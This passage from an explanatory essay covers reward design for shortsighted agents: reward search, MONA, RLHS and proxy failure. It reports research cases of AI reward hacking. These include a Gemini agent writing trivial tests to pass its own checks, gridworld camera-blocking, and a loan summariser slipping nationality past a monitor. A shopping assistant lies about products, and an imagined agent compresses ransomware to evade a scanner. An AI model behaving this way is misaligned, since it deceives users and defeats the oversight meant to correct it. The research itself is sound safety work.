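where *Q*(*a*) is the action's score after planning and a higher τ makes the agent favour the highest score more strongly. Suppose τ is 1. The one-step agent at the fork then responds to the bonus for entering B as follows:

| Bonus | Probability of entering B | Designer's expected return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 27% | 2.91 |
| 1 | 50% | 4.55 |
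| 2 | 73% | 6.19 |
| 4 | 95% | 7.76 |

If the agent always took the highest-scoring action, its behavior would change only when the bonus passed 1, so a search that started with no bonus would have a gradient of zero and no direction to move in.

In a real task, the designer doesn't have this table and must estimate the slope from experience. Leaving out a term that the experiments set to zero, the method updates the weights θ after every action with two rules:

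$$z\leftarrow\beta z+\frac{\nabla_\theta\,\mu(a)}{\mu(a)},\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta+\alpha\,r\,z.$$

The fraction is the direction in which to change the weights to make the latest action more likely. The vector *z* is a running record of these directions, and β determines how quickly it fades. When the designer's reward *r* arrives, the weights move in the recorded direction, by an amount that depends on the step size α. Calculating the fraction requires working out how a change in the weights affects the agent's planning, which takes about as much computation as the planning itself.

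Sorg and colleagues prove that the weights converge under certain conditions. They typically converge to a local optimum, where small changes no longer help but a very different reward might still be better.

They tested the method in the foraging grid, starting from the designer's objective. In this version, an agent with a depth of 0 still counts the reward for its next action, and a depth of 6 is enough to foresee every meal. Adjusting the reward improved results at every depth below 6, but not at 6. With a separate weight for every combination of observation and action, agents at all depths approached the best possible result. With only a few features based on how recently the agent had been somewhere or done something, agents with depths of 3 to 5 approached that result faster, but shallower agents never did.

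The larger set of weights can correct even a completely wrong model, because for any scores the designer wants the actions to have, there is a reward that makes planning produce them exactly. But such a reward specifies what to do in every situation, so the designer is close to dictating the agent's actions.

Learning such a reward can also be slow. Agents given a model that lacked the walls between the corridors still reached the best possible result, but took more than ten times as long. Deeper planning made learning slower, and the agent that ignored the model learned fastest. Sorg and colleagues chose the step size and fading rate that worked best for each curve. The curves don't include the runs needed to find these settings, which a designer with a new task would have to do.

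### Training the agent inside the search

The gradient method changes the reward after every action, but many agents need a long period of training before the effect of a reward is clear. Gupta, Chandak and colleagues (2023), in *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization*, put the whole of training inside the search. The designer supplies a main reward, which measures success, and an auxiliary reward, which is a guess about what might help. An inner level trains the agent on a mixture of the two. An outer level scores the trained agent by the main reward alone and changes the mixture. In simplified notation, the outer level solves

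$$\max_{\phi,\,\gamma'}\;J\bigl(\theta(\phi,\gamma')\bigr)-\lambda\gamma',$$

where φ sets the mixture, γ′ is the discount factor used in training, θ(φ, γ′) is the policy that training produces, and *J* is that policy's return under the main reward. The last term favours mixtures that work with a low discount factor. An agent can learn from such a mixture without counting distant rewards, as the one-step agent can with exact potentials.

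To improve the mixture, the outer level has to calculate how a change in it would affect the trained policy. Storing and retracing every training step would take too much memory in a long run. Gupta and colleagues instead use the fact that the policy stops changing once training has converged. If the mixture then changes slightly, the policy must shift by just enough for its updates to become zero again, and the size of this shift is the effect on the policy. The method therefore assumes that training converges.

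The baselines were adding the two rewards and turning the auxiliary reward into a form of potential-based shaping. In CartPole, the agent moves a cart to balance a pole, and the maximum score is 500. In Mountain Car, the best score was close to 1.

| Task and auxiliary reward | Two-level search | Simple addition | Potential-style shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole, reward for copying a good policy | 487.2 | 498.9 | 8.98 |
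| CartPole, reward for copying a bad policy | 475.5 | 9.04 | 500 |
| Mountain Car, reward for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Mountain Car, reward for high speed | 0.90 | 0.63 | 0.00 |

The two-level search always achieved a score at or near the best. Adding a good auxiliary reward directly worked at least as well, so the main benefit of the search is protection against a poorly chosen auxiliary reward.

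The shaping results do not contradict Ng, Harada and Russell's guarantee, because the auxiliary reward here depended on the action as well as the state. With a bonus of 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that copies the good policy twice in a row is penalized, because it gets 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. A bonus for copying a bad policy can also become a penalty, which may explain the score of 500.

Gupta and colleagues also prove that ordinary shaping has a limitation for the many learning algorithms that adjust a policy using the total reward after each action. Potentials leave the average adjustment unchanged and can make individual adjustments noisier, so these algorithms miss the benefit that potentials bring to a planner with a short horizon.

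### Rewards that change with the learner

A single reward may not suit an agent throughout its training. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Devidze, 2024) describes a teacher that knows the best policy and the value of each state. The teacher observes the learner's current policy and changes the reward to give the learner the most useful information at that stage. Devidze tests the method on a grid of rooms and on a line where the agent must pick up a key before going to the goal. Learners with different starting policies receive different rewards. In another version, the agent designs its own rewards as it learns, without a teacher.

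A teacher that already knows the best policy could often install it directly instead of teaching it through rewards. The adaptive method makes more sense when the learner has to be trained, for example because the teacher can influence it only through rewards. The adaptive method also requires access to the learner during training, which a fixed reward does not.

Language models can choose the features instead of the designer. Eureka, a system presented in 2023, used GPT-4 to write reward functions for simulated robots as program code. The system trained an agent on each version and gave the results back to GPT-4, which revised the code. This is the same search as above, except that the language model proposes the candidates. Code can express conditions that a weighted sum of a few features cannot, and the designer doesn't have to think of every feature in advance. But a larger set of candidates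 is also more likely to include one that scores well for reasons specific to the test.

### Rewards that fit only one learner

People often carry out the same search by hand. A reward that exactly matches the designer's objective may be 1 for success and 0 for everything else, which gives a learning agent little feedback to learn from. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied how experts replace such rewards with more frequent ones by trial and error. In a controlled study that imitated the experts' usual working conditions, they found evidence that the resulting rewards were overfit.

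A deliberate proxy can fit its agent closely, but the fit becomes a fault when the reward depends on something that will change, such as the random numbers in one training run or a setting that another engineer will adjust. In Sorg's task with worms and fish, for example, making the agent take random actions more often made fishing harder to learn, and the best reward switched from worms to fish only at a longer lifetime. For some lifetimes, changing this setting would therefore change which food the designer should reward.

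A designer can test the highest-scoring reward in new runs with different random numbers to see whether it scored well partly by chance. If 125 rewards are equally good and their scores vary only by chance, the best score will be about 2.6 standard deviations too high on average. The new runs are a reliable check only if they play no part in the search, because a person or language model that revises the reward after seeing them will start fitting it to those runs too.

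The designer can check whether a reward suits only one version of the agent by running each reward with several versions, changing one setting at a time. If a reward does well only with the version used in the search, the designer should either keep that setting fixed or repeat the search whenever it changes. The designer's own objective needs the same tuning, or the comparison will be biased toward the proxy. In the worm and fish task, Sorg also searched for the best constant to add to the designer's rewards, since this constant affects how the agent explores. The proxy still did better at every lifetime tested.

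The tests should include agents much more capable than the current one. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) found capability thresholds at which an agent's behaviour changed in kind and its true reward fell sharply. The same can happen at the fork. With a weight of −1 on the designer's reward, the agent earns the designer 8.1 if it looks one or two moves ahead, but only 1 if it looks three ahead. A test with a slightly better planner would not reveal the problem.

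Booth and colleagues also found a mistake that running the same agent more times may not expose. Experts typically judged how good each action was in each state, but learning algorithms maximise the total reward over many steps. Rewards based on such judgements can each look reasonable and still give the wrong behaviour the highest total, as the bonus of 2 did once the fork had a way back. A designer can check for this by adding up the rewards for whole sequences of actions, including loops and failed attempts, to see whether the sequences with the highest totals are the ones the designer would choose.

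## Rewarding each step by its predicted usefulness

A designer may keep an agent's horizon short on purpose, because an agent that looks far ahead can find long schemes that score well but that the designer would reject. In the fork example, once there was a way back, the agent that looked four moves ahead kept returning for its bonus and never reached the 10. An agent trained to maximize only the reward for its next step has no reason to plan such a loop, but it also has no reason to take any other step whose benefit comes later. The overseer, the person or program that scores the agent's steps, therefore has to supply the foresight. It does so by giving each step an approval reward, which is based on a prediction of how useful that step will prove.

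Suppose the overseer at the fork predicts perfectly and sets the approval for each move to the discounted value of the best outcome that can follow it.

| Move | Designer's reward | Approval | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fork to the end of A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Fork to the first point on B | 0 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| First point back to the fork | 0 | 7.29 | 7.29 |
| First point to the second | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Second point to the end of B | 10 | 0 | 10 |

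A one-step agent enters B, goes on and collects the 10. An agent that looks three moves ahead never collects it under the same rewards. From the first point on B, it scores 9 + 0.9 × 10 = 18 for going on, but 7.29 + 0.9 × 8.1 + 0.81 × 9 = 21.87 for going back, entering B again and then going on. It therefore goes back every time it reaches that point. Potential-based shaping prevents this loop by subtracting the potential of the state the agent leaves. Approval rewards don't include this subtraction, so they need an agent with a short horizon.

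### From approval-directed agents to MONA

Paul Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014. In *Approval directed agents*, he worries that machines as intelligent as people, pursuing their own objectives, might shape the future as much as people do. The usual design gives a machine a utility function to maximise. *Abstract approval-direction* instead describes an agent that picks whichever action its human operator would rate most highly "upon reflection". The operator judges actions one at a time, and nobody has to write down the value of every possible future.

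Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, turned this idea into a training method and tested it at Google DeepMind. The name stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". In slightly simplified notation, ordinary reinforcement learning looks for a policy π that chooses, in each state *sᵢ*,

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\Bigl(r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,\pi(s_j))\Bigr).$$

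The sum covers all the rewards that the agent will collect after this step. MONA replaces it with the overseer's approval:

$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_a\bigl(r^I(s_i,a)+r^A(s_i,a)\bigr).$$

Here *rᴵ* is the immediate reward for the step and *rᴬ* is the approval. The researchers let the agent complete a task, then split the record of the run into single steps. They add the approval to each step's reward and apply a standard learning algorithm to the steps.

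The one-step agent at the fork could not use anything past its first move. A language model trained with MONA may be able to reason many steps ahead, but its training never reinforces a step because of rewards the agent received later.

If the approval equals the true value of what follows under the best policy, MONA produces the best policy, as it did at the fork. Farquhar and colleagues also consider approval based on how well an expert would do from the next state. MONA then gets at least as much reward as the expert from every state, so it can improve on the expert instead of just imitating them. Both results assume perfect optimisation and measure success by the specified reward, which may be flawed.

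### What each agent gains from controlling

MONA targets multi-step reward hacking, which Farquhar and colleagues define as an undesired strategy that earns a high return only by combining at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. For example, an agent might block a sensor and then exploit the blocked sensor. In single-step reward hacking, one bad action earns a high reward by itself.

Their theorem compares what the two kinds of agent have an incentive to control. In the theorem, an agent has an incentive to control something if a chain of cause and effect runs from its action, through that thing, to a reward that counts in choosing that action. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, all later rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every state and reward from the current step to the end of the task. Under MONA, only the current step's reward and approval count,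 so the agent has an incentive to control the current state, reward and approval, but no later state or reward.

That list includes the overseer's current approval, so an agent trained with MONA still gains by making the overseer overrate its latest step, but not by setting up higher scores for later steps.

The theorem doesn't guarantee good behaviour, because a step approved for innocent reasons may happen to set up a reward hack, which the agent can then complete without having planned it. Farquhar and colleagues think this is much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks. They also show that a longer horizon doesn't always bring a higher return, using a small decision problem in which an agent optimised over one step gets 91 and an agent optimised over two steps gets −91.

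### An agent that writes its own tests

The agent in the main language-model experiment was a version of Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. For each programming problem, it wrote ten tests and then code to pass them. Another copy of the model scored the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but was not told to check whether they covered the problem. The code's score was the share of the agent's tests it passed, minus 0.002 per character. The code's score counted ten times as much as the tests' score.

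The researchers told the agent that it was a bad programmer who should write incorrect solutions. Gemini models already did well on problems like these, so training would have had little to improve without this instruction.

Ordinary training and MONA used the same scores, but the score for the code affected how the agent learned to write tests only in ordinary training. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training achieved higher measured reward but did worse on high-quality tests that the agent never saw. After about 500 training steps, the ordinarily trained agent typically wrote the same trivial test ten times. For a problem about sorting a list, it tested a list that was already in order and its code returned the input unchanged, while the agent trained with MONA sorted the list.

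The shortcut saved eight characters, worth only 0.016, but the agent lost almost nothing by using the trivial tests. Later in training, the agent settled on tests that it could pass by returning a constant.

It's less obvious why the other agent didn't write trivial tests too. In a podcast interview with David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, Filan (2025) pointed out that a trivial test can be correct, so an agent rewarded only for correctness has no reason to avoid it. Lindner replied that the model was unlikely to start out writing trivial tests, and that the scoring model probably gave more thorough tests higher scores even though its instructions mentioned only correctness. The team had not run a version that rewarded correctness alone.

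A slight preference for thorough tests would be enough. Suppose the scoring model gave thorough tests 1.00 and trivial ones 0.95. After weighting, thorough tests would earn 0.005 more, so an agent trained with MONA would write them. An agent trained in the ordinary way would give up that 0.005 to avoid losing 0.016 on the code. If the scores were equal, the outcome under MONA would depend on the model's initial habits. The experiment therefore supports only the claim that removing the incentive to cheat works if something else favours the honest step, even weakly. This claim is narrower than the theorem alone might suggest.

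Agents don't always learn the hack under ordinary training, in which case MONA has nothing to prevent. Farquhar and colleagues also built an auction game in which they expected ordinarily trained bidders to collude by taking turns winning at very low prices. The bidders tried various ways of colluding, including hiding their limits in the digits of their bids, but ended up bidding up to those limits, as they did under MONA. The researchers suspect problems with the learning set-up and left the game out of their main results.

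### How good the overseer's foresight must be

Farquhar and colleagues varied the quality of the approval in Camera Dropbox, a simulated four-by-four grid. The agent is meant to push one box into a hole, and the run ends when a camera detects a box going in. The agent earns 1 for each box pushed into the hole and loses 0.01 for each step, so it can nearly double its reward by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

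In *MONA* (2025), the approval was the calculated value of each state to an agent that pushed in only one box, plus random noise. The plots show noise with standard deviations of 0, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. The researchers also varied the horizon, from MONA's single step up to ordinary reinforcement learning over the whole task.

With exact approval, the one-step agent did what the designer wanted, but agents with longer horizons learned to block the camera. With noisier approval, agents with short horizons failed the task more often, partly because the differences in value between states are small. Moving one step closer to scoring raises a state's value by only about 0.01, so noise of 0.3 can easily make the wrong square look best. A longer horizon lets the agent take into account the real reward for a box, but if it is long enough, the agent also takes into account the reward for blocking the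 camera. Blocking the camera takes extra moves, so some horizons are long enough for the task but too short for the hack. Farquhar and colleagues report that even with large noise they could find a horizon that gave strong performance without reward hacking.

This tolerance has limits. At the 0.9 noise level, agents trained with approval were worse at avoiding reward hacking than agents trained without it, although the agents without approval needed a longer horizon to complete the task. The noise averaged zero, unlike the errors of an overseer who consistently overrates one kind of step. The researchers could also pick a good horizon because they could count the hacks. In another version of the game, the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, and the more boxes it needed, the longer the horizon could safely be. A designer who doesn't know what the hack will look like has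 to guess how many steps it would take, and it is safer to guess too few than too many.

MONA can remove the hack from an agent that has already learned it, as well as keep an agent from discovering it. In a further test, the researchers started training from a policy that always blocked the camera. MONA replaced this behaviour with the intended one in about as many steps as an untrained agent needed to learn it.

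### Approval based on outcomes

In a third experiment, a model summarised loan applications and then decided them from its own summaries. Ordinary training taught it to get the applicant's nationality past a monitor and use it in the decision, but MONA did not. The problem returned when the researchers based the approval on results. They had a fixed second model make the decision from each summary, and used that decision's score as the approval for the summary. The agent soon learned to write summaries whose tone led the second model to the highest-scoring decision.

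The agent still optimised one step at a time. But a summary now earned approval because it worked, whether or not anyone could see why, and the decision score was designed to favour using nationality. An overseer who has to predict a step's usefulness can reward only the advantages they can see. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer rather than on its real consequences. They rank six ways of setting approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

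| How the overseer sets the approval | Which steps it encourages |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Only steps that would help the overseer, which is very restrictive |
| Predicts the step's value if the agent carries on | Steps whose usefulness the overseer can see |
| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | Also hacks that the predictor notices but doesn't report |
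| Finishes the task themselves, in a simulator or for real | Also hacks that the agent can nudge the overseer into completing |
| Lets the agent finish in a simulator | Nearly everything ordinary training would, except hacks that need details missing from the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish for real and uses the final reward | The same steps as ordinary training |

They expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, and they used it in their main experiments. With a prediction market, a better forecast can be worse for the designer. Traders might spot the nationality hidden in a loan summary and correctly bet on a high score, and the overseer would then unknowingly reward the hack.

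Farquhar and colleagues left it to others to compare these methods in a realistic setting. Heath (2026) began this work on a small scale in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*. He trained two simple classifiers on sample runs, one to predict the intended behaviour and one to predict hacking, and replaced exact approval with the first probability minus the second.

| | Reward hacking | Intended behaviour |
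|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows come from data released with the original code, so they do not replicate the training independently. The last row comes from a run of 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and Heath ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to hack. So the zero in the last row may mean only that the approval was too weak to teach the agent anything, and longer training could bring back competence, hacking or both.

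### Showing evaluators what happens next

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) recommend nearly the opposite. Developers commonly train language models on people's ratings of their answers, and people usually give these ratings before they know how the advice turned out. The ratings therefore depend partly on people's forecasts of how it will turn out, which the model's answer can influence. For example, a shopping assistant that falsely claims a television has 8K resolution gets a good rating from a customer who hasn't yet unpacked it.

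Their remedy is to simulate the consequences before collecting a rating. A simulated customer talks to the assistant and decides what to buy, a language model checks whether the purchase meets the customer's needs, and the evaluator then gives a rating. In the main experiments, a large language model played both the customer and the evaluator. Over the course of training on immediate ratings, satisfaction rose but the customer's real benefit fell below zero, whereas both rose when the ratings were based on simulated outcomes.

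The researchers then tested assistants trained in each way on 200 people, who had to choose a product with hidden features. The benefit was −1 for a product that didn't meet the person's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and between 0 and 1 for a suitable product, depending on how close its price was to that of the cheapest suitable one.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated outcome |
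|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction afterwards (out of 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average benefit | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The two assistants' immediate ratings were almost the same, so a designer who saw only those would have had no reason to prefer the second. The second assistant improved mainly in honesty about the products. It improved only slightly on a separate test of sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear, scoring 0.667 compared with 0.685 for the original model and 0.700 for the model trained on immediate ratings (lower is better).

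Liang and colleagues argue that the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. Its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer, so the assistant can't gain by distorting the forecast. But the assistant can still influence what the customer buys, so if the simulation overrates one product, the assistant earns better ratings by steering customers towards it.

Farquhar and colleagues reject this method for future systems that people cannot fully understand. They classify it as feedback from hindsight and cite the loan experiment as an example of such feedback failing. They would keep the overseer's predictions and deal with flattery in other ways, such as giving people tools to judge work they could not judge unaided.

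In both experiments, a model that isn't being trained acts on the agent's output, and the result determines the feedback. The shopping assistant improved because the outcome measure recorded whether the customer got a suitable product. In the loan task, the outcome measure was biased, and training on it taught the agent to exploit the bias. Which kind of feedback is better therefore depends on whether the agent can more easily manipulate the overseer's forecast or exploit the outcome measure.

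A direct test would need a task in which a single answer can sway the evaluator and the outcome measure can misjudge results. The designer could vary the severity of each weakness, train agents with each kind of feedback, and compare them on a measure not used in training. Liang and colleagues' shopping task has the first weakness, and Farquhar and colleagues' loan task has the second. Until someone varies both together, designers have to judge from the task which feedback to use. A buyer can easily check whether a television has 8K resolution once it arrives, so simulated outcomes suit the shopping assistant. If the agent can tamper with the measurement, or if nobody can tell a good result from a bad one, the overseer's prediction is the safer basis for reward.

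### Costs and objections

MONA doesn't prevent hacks that take only one step. In the programming task, the agent could write thorough tests and then write code that looked up the expected answer to each one. Lindner told Filan that this sometimes happened and that the penalty for long code was meant to prevent it. He argues for MONA on the grounds that an agent has fewer ways to deceive the overseer in one step than in ten, so the remaining ones are easier to detect and fix.

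Much then depends on what counts as a step. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step as large as the overseer can evaluate accurately, but small enough that no single step could do unacceptable harm. For a very capable agent, the steps might have to be very short, though they don't know how short.

The agent is also limited by what its overseer knows. If the overseer at the fork doesn't know about the 10, entering B earns no approval and the agent takes A, whereas an agent trained in the ordinary way might find the 10 by trial and error. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, played in its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol. Expert players first thought the move was a blunder and later recognised it as brilliant, so an agent trained on their approval would have been unlikely to learn it. This would be a pure loss in Go, where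 the rules define winning exactly, but when the reward may be wrong, a move that no expert understands could either be brilliant or exploit an error in the reward.

Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025 because those systems were still weak and did relatively low-stakes work, though agents have become much more capable since. The researchers advised developers to monitor for reward hacking first, but warned about using the monitor's verdicts in training. Suppose an agent trained to make money discovers that it can send ransomware, and a scanner catches the malicious code. If the developers penalise the agent whenever the scanner finds something, ordinary training may teach it to compress the code so that the scanner misses it. Under MONA, compressing the code brings no extra approval because it doesn't look useful to the overseer.

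A deeper objection is that an AI system trained one step at a time may still learn to plan ahead. Filan attributes one version to a 2020 post by the researcher Richard Ngo. An AI system writes the first paragraph of a book, and the overseer approves or disapproves by imagining how the rest will go. If the book is going to turn into propaganda for AI, but the overseer fails to see this or expects the book to sell well, the opening earns high approval. Because the overseer judges each step by predicting what will follow, training has rewarded the system for planning a whole book that the overseer misjudges.

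Elsewhere in the interview, Lindner said that the early steps of a hack usually look odd, and that people would give them a lower score even without working out what they were for. This is plausible for repeating one test ten times, but less so for a well-written opening paragraph.

The agent may also have long-term aims that did not come from this training. Farquhar and colleagues accept that a model given a lasting character by its developers might pursue reward hacks that its reinforcement learning never encouraged. MONA removed the camera-blocking habit in the gridworld because the agent blocked the camera during training and earned less approval for it. If an agent behaved well throughout training and saved a plan for afterwards, the approval rewards would give it no reason to drop it.

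## What happens when the designer's forecast is wrong

A designer chooses a proxy for one environment and one agent. If either differs from the forecast, the term that corrects for the agent's limited foresight can do more harm than the limited foresight itself. The harm depends on the forecast error (the gap between the environment the designer assumed and the one the agent encounters) and on how much the agent's abilities have changed. A proxy can also fail when both forecasts are right, because the designer left out something that mattered.

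### When the environment shifts

In the food-storage example, the designer's estimate had an error variance of 1 and the agent's had 4. The correction made the agent give the designer's estimate a weight of 0.8, which reduced the expected loss from 4 to 0.8. Rayo and Robson assume that the designer's estimate is right on average. They do not consider the case where winters have changed since the designer collected the records, so that the estimate is off by a fixed amount *d*. The calculations below apply their formula to that case.

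The agent's choice contains 0.8 of the bias, so the loss rises by 0.64*d*²:

$$L_{\text{proxy}}=0.8^2(1+d^2)+0.2^2\times4=0.8+0.64d^2.$$

| Bias in the designer's estimate | Loss with the proxy | Loss with the designer's own objective | Loss if the designer dictates the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.44 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 3.36 | 4 | 5 |
| 2.24 | 4.00 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 6.56 | 4 | 10 |

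The designer's own objective is unaffected, because an agent with that objective ignores the designer's estimate. To find the general break-even point, set the proxy's loss equal to the agent's variance *vₜ*:

$$\lambda^2(v_s+d^2)+(1-\lambda)^2v_t=v_t\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;v_s+d^2=\frac{2-\lambda}{\lambda}\,v_t=2v_s+v_t\;\;\Rightarrow\;\;d^2=v_s+v_t.$$

The second step uses λ = *vₜ*/(*vₛ* + *vₜ*). Here the variances add up to 5, so the proxy stops being worthwhile at a bias of about 2.24.

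That sum is also the variance of the gap between the two estimates when neither is biased. The break-even bias is therefore only as large as the typical disagreement between designer and agent, so a bias of that size would be hard to detect in a single winter. The break-even bias is slightly smaller when the designer's estimate is more precise, because the agent relies on that estimate more. If the agent's variance is 4, the break-even bias is 2.83 when the designer's variance is 4, and close to 2 when the designer's variance is close to 0.

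The designer may also be unbiased but overconfident. If the designer sets the correction for a variance of 1 and the true variance is *v*, the loss is 0.64*v* + 0.16. The proxy is worse than the designer's own objective when *v* exceeds 6.

At the fork, the designer has more room for error. Path A always returns 1, while path B returns 8.1 if it is open and 0 if it is blocked. Steering a one-step agent into B gives a higher expected return than A if the probability that B is open is above 1/8.1, or about 12.3%. If B closes permanently, the same threshold applies to the share of trips made before it closes. Over 100 trips with the bonus, the designer still gets a higher total return than from A if B closes after the thirteenth.

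The margin is this wide because the alternative is so poor and because a blocked path costs nothing except the missed reward. If entering a blocked path also did damage worth 20, B would have to be open about 75% of the time. The margin disappears for an agent that can see the blockage. Suppose B is open half the time, and compare the average returns:

| Agent | Designer's own objective | Bonus of 2 for entering B |
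|---|---|---|
| Looks one move ahead | 1.00 | 4.05 |
| Looks three moves ahead | 4.55 | 4.05 |

The three-step agent takes A whenever B is blocked if it is given the designer's own objective. Adding the bonus makes it take B anyway, because B then scores 2 and A scores 1, even though its lookahead shows that the blocked path ends without a reward.

Rayo and Robson point to a real case of this kind. They cite the demographic transition, in which incomes rose but fertility fell, as evidence that people readily give up expected offspring for other things. They suggest that contraception and other modern changes may have left our inherited preferences no longer optimal for producing offspring. A desire for sex could stand in for a desire for children when sex usually led to children, but contraception lets people satisfy that desire without having children.

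This error differs from a biased estimate because the correction formula takes as given how actions lead to outcomes, and contraception changes that relationship. Telling the agent about the change doesn't help, since people who use contraception know what it does. In the earlier example, the worker's effort *x* earns σ*x* and costs *x*²/2, the designer estimates σ at 10, and the correction gives that estimate a weight of 0.8. Suppose effort now earns nothing and the worker correctly estimates σ at 0. The worker would stop if given the designer's own objective, but with the proxy still chooses an effort of 8, and the outcome is −32.

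The contraception case is limited evidence. Rayo and Robson mention it only in passing, without data. They don't model natural selection, and they claim that the mechanism was optimal only for hunter-gatherers. Their measure of offspring is adjusted for quality, so having fewer children and investing more in each is not necessarily a loss by that measure. Nobody can observe people who want only offspring, so we can't check whether they would now do better. The case makes it plausible that a proxy can persist after the conditions that justified it have gone, but it doesn't show how much is lost as a result. Still, it is a more severe example than Sorg and colleagues' exchange of rewards between Dark Room and Windy, where the agent made the same type of mistake in both environments.

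### When the agent improves

A correction can also become outdated when the agent's estimates improve, even if the environment stays the same. For example, the designer's variance might remain at 1 while the agent's falls below 4, but the designer keeps the correction set for a variance of 4.

| Agent's error variance | Designer's own objective | Old correction | Recalculated correction |
|---|---|---|---|
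| 4 | 4.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 0 |

With the old correction, the loss is 0.64 + 0.04*v*, where *v* is the agent's current error variance. With the designer's own objective, the loss is *v*. The old correction is therefore worse once *v* falls below 0.64/0.96, or about 0.67, which is a sixth of its original value. Under the old correction, even an agent that knows the right answer almost perfectly still gives the designer's estimate 80% of the weight in its choice.

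A designer who looks only at results under the proxy would miss the problem, because those results keep improving slightly. In the table, the loss falls from 0.80 to 0.65, but the designer's own objective would have reduced it to 0.25 by then.

As the agent improves, the proxy also becomes less robust to a changed environment. If the designer's estimate has a bias of *d*, the old correction is worse than the designer's own objective when the agent's variance *v* is below (2/3)(1 + *d*²). The largest bias at which the old correction is still no worse therefore falls from 2.24 when the variance is 4 to 0.71 when it is 1.

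In the storage example the proxy gets worse gradually, but at the fork one more move of foresight can make it fail. Suppose again that the agent can step back from the first point on B to the start. The earlier bonus of 2 left a one-step agent indifferent between going on and going back, so the designer now gives a bonus of 3 for entering B and 1 for the second move, so that even a one-step agent has a reason to keep going. The table shows how agents with different horizons score the two moves from the first point.

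| Planning horizon | Going on | Stepping back | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 1 | 0 | Reaches the 10 |
| 2 moves | 10 | 2.70 | Reaches the 10 |
| 3 moves | 10 | 3.51 | Reaches the 10 |
| 4 moves | 10 | 10.80 | Steps back and re-enters forever |
| 6 moves | 10 | 11.45 | Steps back and re-enters forever |
| Unlimited | 10 | 14.21 | Steps back and re-enters forever |

The four-step agent plans to step back, collect the 3 and the 1 again, and then finish, which scores 0.9 × 3 + 0.81 × 1 + 0.729 × 10 = 10.8. As before, it faces the same choice each time it comes back, so it never finishes. The designer's return falls from 8.1 to 0. The results at horizons of one to three moves give no sign of this failure, because all three agents behave perfectly.

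A smaller bonus for entering would have been safe if the final reward were 10, as forecast. With a bonus of 1 for the second move, stepping back is worth more than going on only if the bonus for entering is above about 2.11, so bonuses of 2 and 1 lead an agent with any horizon to the final reward. But if that reward turns out to be 9, going on from the first point is worth 9.1 and stepping back is worth 9.17, so agents that look at least four moves ahead get stuck in the loop. With these bonuses, stepping back becomes the better choice when the final reward is below about 9.4.

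Under potential-based shaping, by contrast, a round trip from the fork to the first point and back changes the agent's score by (0.9² − 1) × 8.1, or −1.54. The first point's potential cancels out, so an error in it can't make the loop a source of reward.

An inaccurate potential can still trap an agent with a short horizon, because it counts the potential of the last state in its plan. If the designer gives the first point a potential of 12 instead of 9, a two-step agent at that point values going on to the end at 9 and stepping back and re-entering at 0.81 × 12 = 9.72, so it loops forever. Agents that look three or more moves ahead go on and collect the 10. A mistake in the potentials therefore does less damage as the agent's foresight improves, whereas a plain bonus can work well until the agent looks far enough ahead to exploit it.

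It is hard to say how quickly an agent might outgrow its proxy, but language models have improved fast. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports each model's time horizon, which is how long skilled people take to do the tasks that the model completes half the time. According to a review of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's 2025 paper, the horizon was 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and nearly two hours for o3, and had been doubling about every seven months, or roughly tripling each year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis of METR's revised data from 2026, puts the recent rate at about tenfold a year but forecasts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027.

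The trend in AI time horizons is more certain than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, while the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks between 2 and 30 minutes long differ little in difficulty for AI systems. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

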